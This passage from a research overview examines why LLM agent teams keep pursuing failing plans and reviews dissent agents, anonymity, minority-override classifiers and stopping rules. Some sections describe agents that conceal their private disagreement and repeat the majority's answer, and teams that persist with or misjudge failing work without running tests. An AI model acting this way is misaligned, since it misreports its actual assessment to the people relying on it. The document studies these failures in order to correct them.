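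Suppose that continuing is worthwhile only while this chance is above one in three. A leader that remembers every failure and reasons correctly would stop after 14 patches. If the decision instead passes to a new agent every ten patches, and each agent starts with an empty context, no agent sees more than ten failures. Even at the end of its turn, an agent reasoning correctly from what it knew would put the chance at 37 per cent, so the team would never stop.

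A successor therefore needs the evidence against the design without the old leader's arguments for it. The full log of failed attempts may not be the best way to provide this, because Xiao and Yu's dead-end histories contained no arguments but still made most models less likely to change course. A short statement that forty patches had failed, and why each one did, might avoid that effect, but nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of handover on a failing plan.

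## Dissenters, stopping rules and outside checks

Developers can also get a team to reconsider its plan without changing the authority structure. An agent told to object can raise evidence that the others have ignored. Hiding who wrote each message can stop agents from dropping a sound objection out of deference, and a stopping rule can set in advance how much failure should end the plan. These measures address different problems, so a dissenter is of little use if the team's main problem is that no agent ran the tests.

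### Real and assigned dissent in human groups

*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) tested how dissent affects a group's commitment to a losing investment. Participants first decided alone how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members had either similar or different preferences. In some groups, one member had to play devil's advocate, arguing against the group's view regardless of their own opinion. Escalation over several decisions fell in groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

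An assigned critic may therefore be a poor substitute for a member with real doubts. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes the bias that dissent should correct, in which groups look for information that supports the option they already favour. But according to research summarised in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people who play devil's advocate can struggle to argue points they don't believe, and their objections can be superficial. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups and found that real disagreement before a discussion also helped, although the groups' task was to find the right answer, not to leave a failing plan.

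Three copies of one model usually start out agreeing, so they resemble the groups in which an assigned critic has the weakest support. Mixing different models may provide some real disagreement, but only a limited amount, because their errors differ only to a limited extent.

### Getting LLM agents to object

An LLM agent may give one answer in private and repeat the majority's answer in public. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when this stops a team from correcting itself. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the visible majority withholds its view with probability c. If it does, it adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a. The net correction rate γ measures how much more often visible dissent moves agents towards the right answer than away from it. When only a few agents are right,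 each round multiplies their number by

1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ.

The correct minority therefore grows only if c is below γ/(γ + a). With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the limit is 0.55, so the team can recover even if its agents hide about half of their disagreements. The result applies only when each agent reads at least three others, so it does not cover the three-agent shop team.

In tests with nine LLMs, discussion helped more when agents were told to be honest and less when the instructions stressed cohesion. Forcing agents to state their private answers helped only one of four models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private. Turning reasoning off also helped, since reasoning models adopted the majority's answer more readily. Soffer and colleagues, however, found that reasoning reduced conformity, so its effect seems to depend on the task or the measure.

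If no agent has doubts, developers can assign an agent to raise them. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, added a "catfish agent" to teams answering medical questions. A moderator first rates the question's difficulty. On easy questions, the catfish agent only checks the moderator's diagnosis, but on harder ones it joins the experts' discussion. It objects mildly when the experts start to agree on thin evidence, and forcefully when they agree quickly without any criticism.

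The table shows results for GPT-4o on hard medical exam questions, in percentages. Silent agreement means that the agents accepted an answer without discussing it:

| Where the catfish agent worked | Correct answers | Silent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36 | 62 |
| With the moderator only | 39 | 52 |
| With the experts only | 44 | 33 |
| With both, in a neutral tone | 45 | 23 |
| With both, in an adjusted tone | 50 | 17 |

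The figures for silent agreement come from only 30 to 43 questions of medium difficulty per row. Silent agreement is also a weak sign of error. In one older medical system, agents agreed silently on 64 per cent of all questions and on 62 per cent of those they got wrong.

An objection also gives the other agents extra turns to reconsider, and none of the versions gave them those turns without the dissent. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, agents that revised their answers alone did at least as well as agents that debated. The catfish agent is a tested way to start a discussion, but nobody seems to have tested it on a plan that the team had already spent effort on.

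### The cost of siding with the minority

Once an agent has objected, the team must decide whether to believe it. In *Minority Sentinel*, agents from three companies debated 1,754 questions and ended with a two-to-one split on 686 of them. The lone agent was right in 175 of those cases, about one in four. A team that always sided with it would have corrected 175 answers but replaced 511 correct answers with wrong ones, lowering accuracy by 19 percentage points.

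The paper's rule uses a small statistical classifier to estimate the chance that the lone agent is right. Its inputs include how much support each side's reasoning received, and whether the lone agent kept its position and offered new arguments. The rule overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, and raised accuracy by 1.7 points. When GPT-4o judged the same debates, it overturned 164 majorities, only 70 of them correctly, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The researchers chose the classifier's cut-off for each set of questions using results from that same set, so the 1.7-point gain may be somewhat overstated.

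On a quiz, a wrongly overturned majority costs exactly as much as a rightly overturned one gains. Plans are different. Let A be the loss from stopping a sound plan and B the loss from continuing a failing one. The team should side with a lone agent that wants to stop if the probability that the plan is failing exceeds

A / (A + B).

If stopping a sound plan is three times as harmful as continuing a failing one, stopping is justified only when the probability that the plan is failing is above 75 per cent. A classifier could estimate that probability only after training on many past plans already known to be sound or failing, and few developers have such a record.

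### Hiding who said what

Anonymity is meant to stop an agent from giving up a sound view because another agent disagrees. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran debates among five copies of a model, each of which read the answer of one peer. They defined conformity as the share of disagreements after which the agent gives the peer's previous answer, and obstinacy as the share after which it repeats its own. The two can add up to less than 1 because an agent may switch to a third answer.

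Choi and colleagues model the gap between the two as

conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight on peer − weight on self)] / total belief.

The first difference should average out to zero among copies of one model, since each copy is as likely as the other to hold the stronger answer. Any remaining gap then comes from the labels. To remove them, the researchers replaced "your most recent opinion" and the "other agents' opinions" with a list of unattributed opinions in random order. These are the results for questions about professional medicine:

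| Model | Conformity, labels shown | Obstinacy, labels shown | Conformity, anonymous | Obstinacy, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Across four sets of questions, the labels made agents more likely to side with their peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. In the other two, both involving Mistral, the labels made agents more likely to keep their own answers.

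An even split between conformity and obstinacy shows only that the agent treats both answers alike, which it would also do if it chose at random. The effect of anonymity on right and wrong answers is more useful evidence. When Qwen 32B read a peer's wrong answer to a medical question, anonymity made it 64 per cent less likely to abandon its own right answer. Anonymity also made it 15 per cent less likely to correct its own wrong answer after reading a peer's right one.

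The direction of the effect may depend on the prompt. Batra and colleagues found that labelling a message as the agent's own work made the agent favour it, whereas the labels in this experiment mostly made agents favour the peer. Anonymity also leaves the repeated text in place, and that text accounted for most of the pull in Hu and Qu's tests. In the shop team, anonymity could also hide which agent ran the tests, which is useful to know.

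### When to repair, replan or abandon

Even an agent that receives every objection needs a way to decide whether the damage to its plan justifies giving up. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) extends the continuation rule from two options to three. V is the value of completing the best plan now available, and W is the value of abandoning the goal. The depth of the damage, d, is the share of the n remaining actions that are broken or depend on a broken action.

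Repairing the plan costs c_R(d) and leaves a result worth Δ(d) less than a fresh plan would give. It also changes a share δ_R(d) of the actions. Each changed action costs σ, the stability price, because people or other agents may have relied on the old plan. A fresh plan costs c_P and changes a share δ_P of the actions. The options are therefore worth:

- **Repair:** V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ·δ_R(d)·n
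- **Replan:** V − c_P − σ·δ_P·n
- **Abandon:** W

Repair beats abandonment when

Δ(d) + c_R(d) + σ·δ_R(d)·n < V − W.

The left side grows with the depth of the damage while the right side stays the same. So if repair is worthwhile for slight damage but not for total damage, the agent should switch at exactly one depth.

Take Tewari's illustrative values: n = 30, V = 40, W = 30, c_P = 3, δ_P = 0.8, c_R = 6d^1.2, Δ = 8d^1.5 and δ_R = 0.25d. The options are then worth:

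| Option | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair, 20 per cent damaged | 38.0 | 37.7 |
| Repair, 50 per cent damaged | 33.6 | 32.7 |
| Repair, 80 per cent damaged | 28.2 | 26.7 |
| Replan | 31.0 | 25.0 |
| Abandon | 30.0 | 30.0 |

If half of the plan is damaged, the agent should repair it whether the penalty for changing the plan (σ) is 0.25 or 0.5. If 80 per cent is damaged, it should make a new plan when σ is 0.25 and abandon the goal when σ is 0.5. A high σ can justify keeping a worse plan, which an observer could mistake for escalation of commitment.

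These figures assume that a repair always works. Tewari also analyses repairs that can fail, after which the agent makes a new plan. With half of the plan damaged and σ = 0.25, trying a repair first is worthwhile only if it has at least about a 50 per cent chance of success, which the shop team's fortieth patch is unlikely to have.

The depth of the damage depends on which actions in the plan rely on which others. If 30 actions form a single sequence, breaking one at random affects 15.5 actions on average, counting the broken one. If they form three separate sequences of ten, it affects 5.5. A fault in the shop's second copy of the stock figures is deep if most of the other code relies on that copy.

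Tewari also includes "patch debt", an ongoing penalty that rises with each repair. If this penalty can grow large enough, the agent should eventually rebuild, even if each new fault is small. Tewari checked the mathematics numerically but did not test the theory on agents. To estimate Δ, a real team would have to occasionally try both repairing and replanning after the same failure.

### When checks and repairs are unreliable

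Tewari's basic model assumes that the agent knows how deep the damage is. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, deal with a loop in which the checks can be wrong and repairs can do harm. Let b be the probability that the current version is correct, α the chance that a repair fixes a wrong version, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. One more repair changes the probability of being correct by

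(1 − b)·α − b·β,

which is positive only if b is below α/(α + β).

Wu and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen model on school mathematics. Under ordinary conditions, α was 0.42 and β was 0.02, so repair was worthwhile up to a break-even point of about a 95 per cent chance that the answer was already right. Five compulsory repairs raised accuracy from 74.0 to 87.5 per cent. In a stress test, the repairing model received a corrupted copy of the problem, and β rose to 0.79. The break-even point fell to 29 per cent, and five repairs cut accuracy from 70.0 to 11.6 per cent.

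The stopping rule estimates b from eight verdicts per round. In the stress test it reached 72.2 per cent accuracy with an average of 0.72 repairs, which was much better than making five repairs but not clearly better than making none. The rule failed when Llama 3 8B judged its own answers, with accuracy of 22.3 per cent against 80.3 per cent without repairs, because the model accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. A fallback that replaced an answer only if the new version got at least five more of the eight votes than the old one kept accuracy at 79.3 per cent.

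This rule corrects the decision about whether to keep revising, but it has no option to abandon the task. If the shop design is hopeless, α is zero, and a team following the rule would stop revising and submit the broken program. A developer would have to combine it with the continuation rule so that the team also considers trying a new design or abandoning the task.

### Who should apply the rule

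The agent that made the plan has the most information about it, but its estimates may be the least reliable. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) examined whether people escalate their commitment because they look for evidence that supports their earlier decision or interpret evidence in its favour. An LLM planner may also stick to its earlier judgement, as Kumaran and colleagues' model did.

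A peer that took part in the discussion is only slightly more independent, especially if it runs on the same model. Even an agent from outside the team can absorb the team's mistakes by reading its whole debate, which may be why GPT-4o overturned so many correct majorities. A better candidate is an agent that took no part in the plan, starts with a short factual record and can run the tests itself. Song's reviews in new sessions give this some support, but only for finding separate errors in finished work.

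Human groups also did better with an outside helper. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 groups of three people, who had to choose a job candidate from information divided among them. In some groups, an LLM summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate by raising alternatives when people agreed too quickly. It didn't know which candidate was best and had no vote. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 per cent of groups with the LLM and 32.6 per cent of groups without it. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from playing devil's advocate, because the same groups also received the summaries and prompts.

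A checker that is separate from the planner can still be unreliable. On school mathematics, Wu and colleagues' separate verifier, trained to score reasoning, accepted right answers about 80 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For models judging their own answers, the difference was between 3 and 46 points. But on tool-use tasks with several turns, it was only 12 points for the benchmark's official checking software. Even with the accurate mathematics verifier, five compulsory repairs cut accuracy in its test from 72.7 to 9.7 per cent.

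A team could combine these devices by having the planner set a limit on failed patches before work starts, when it has no failures to justify. Ordinary software can count the patches, and an outside agent can decide what happens at the limit. Its decision must bind the team, much as Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead had permission to change any file. In the earlier handover example, the limit would be 14 patches. No published experiment seems to have tested this combination on an LLM team with a failing plan.
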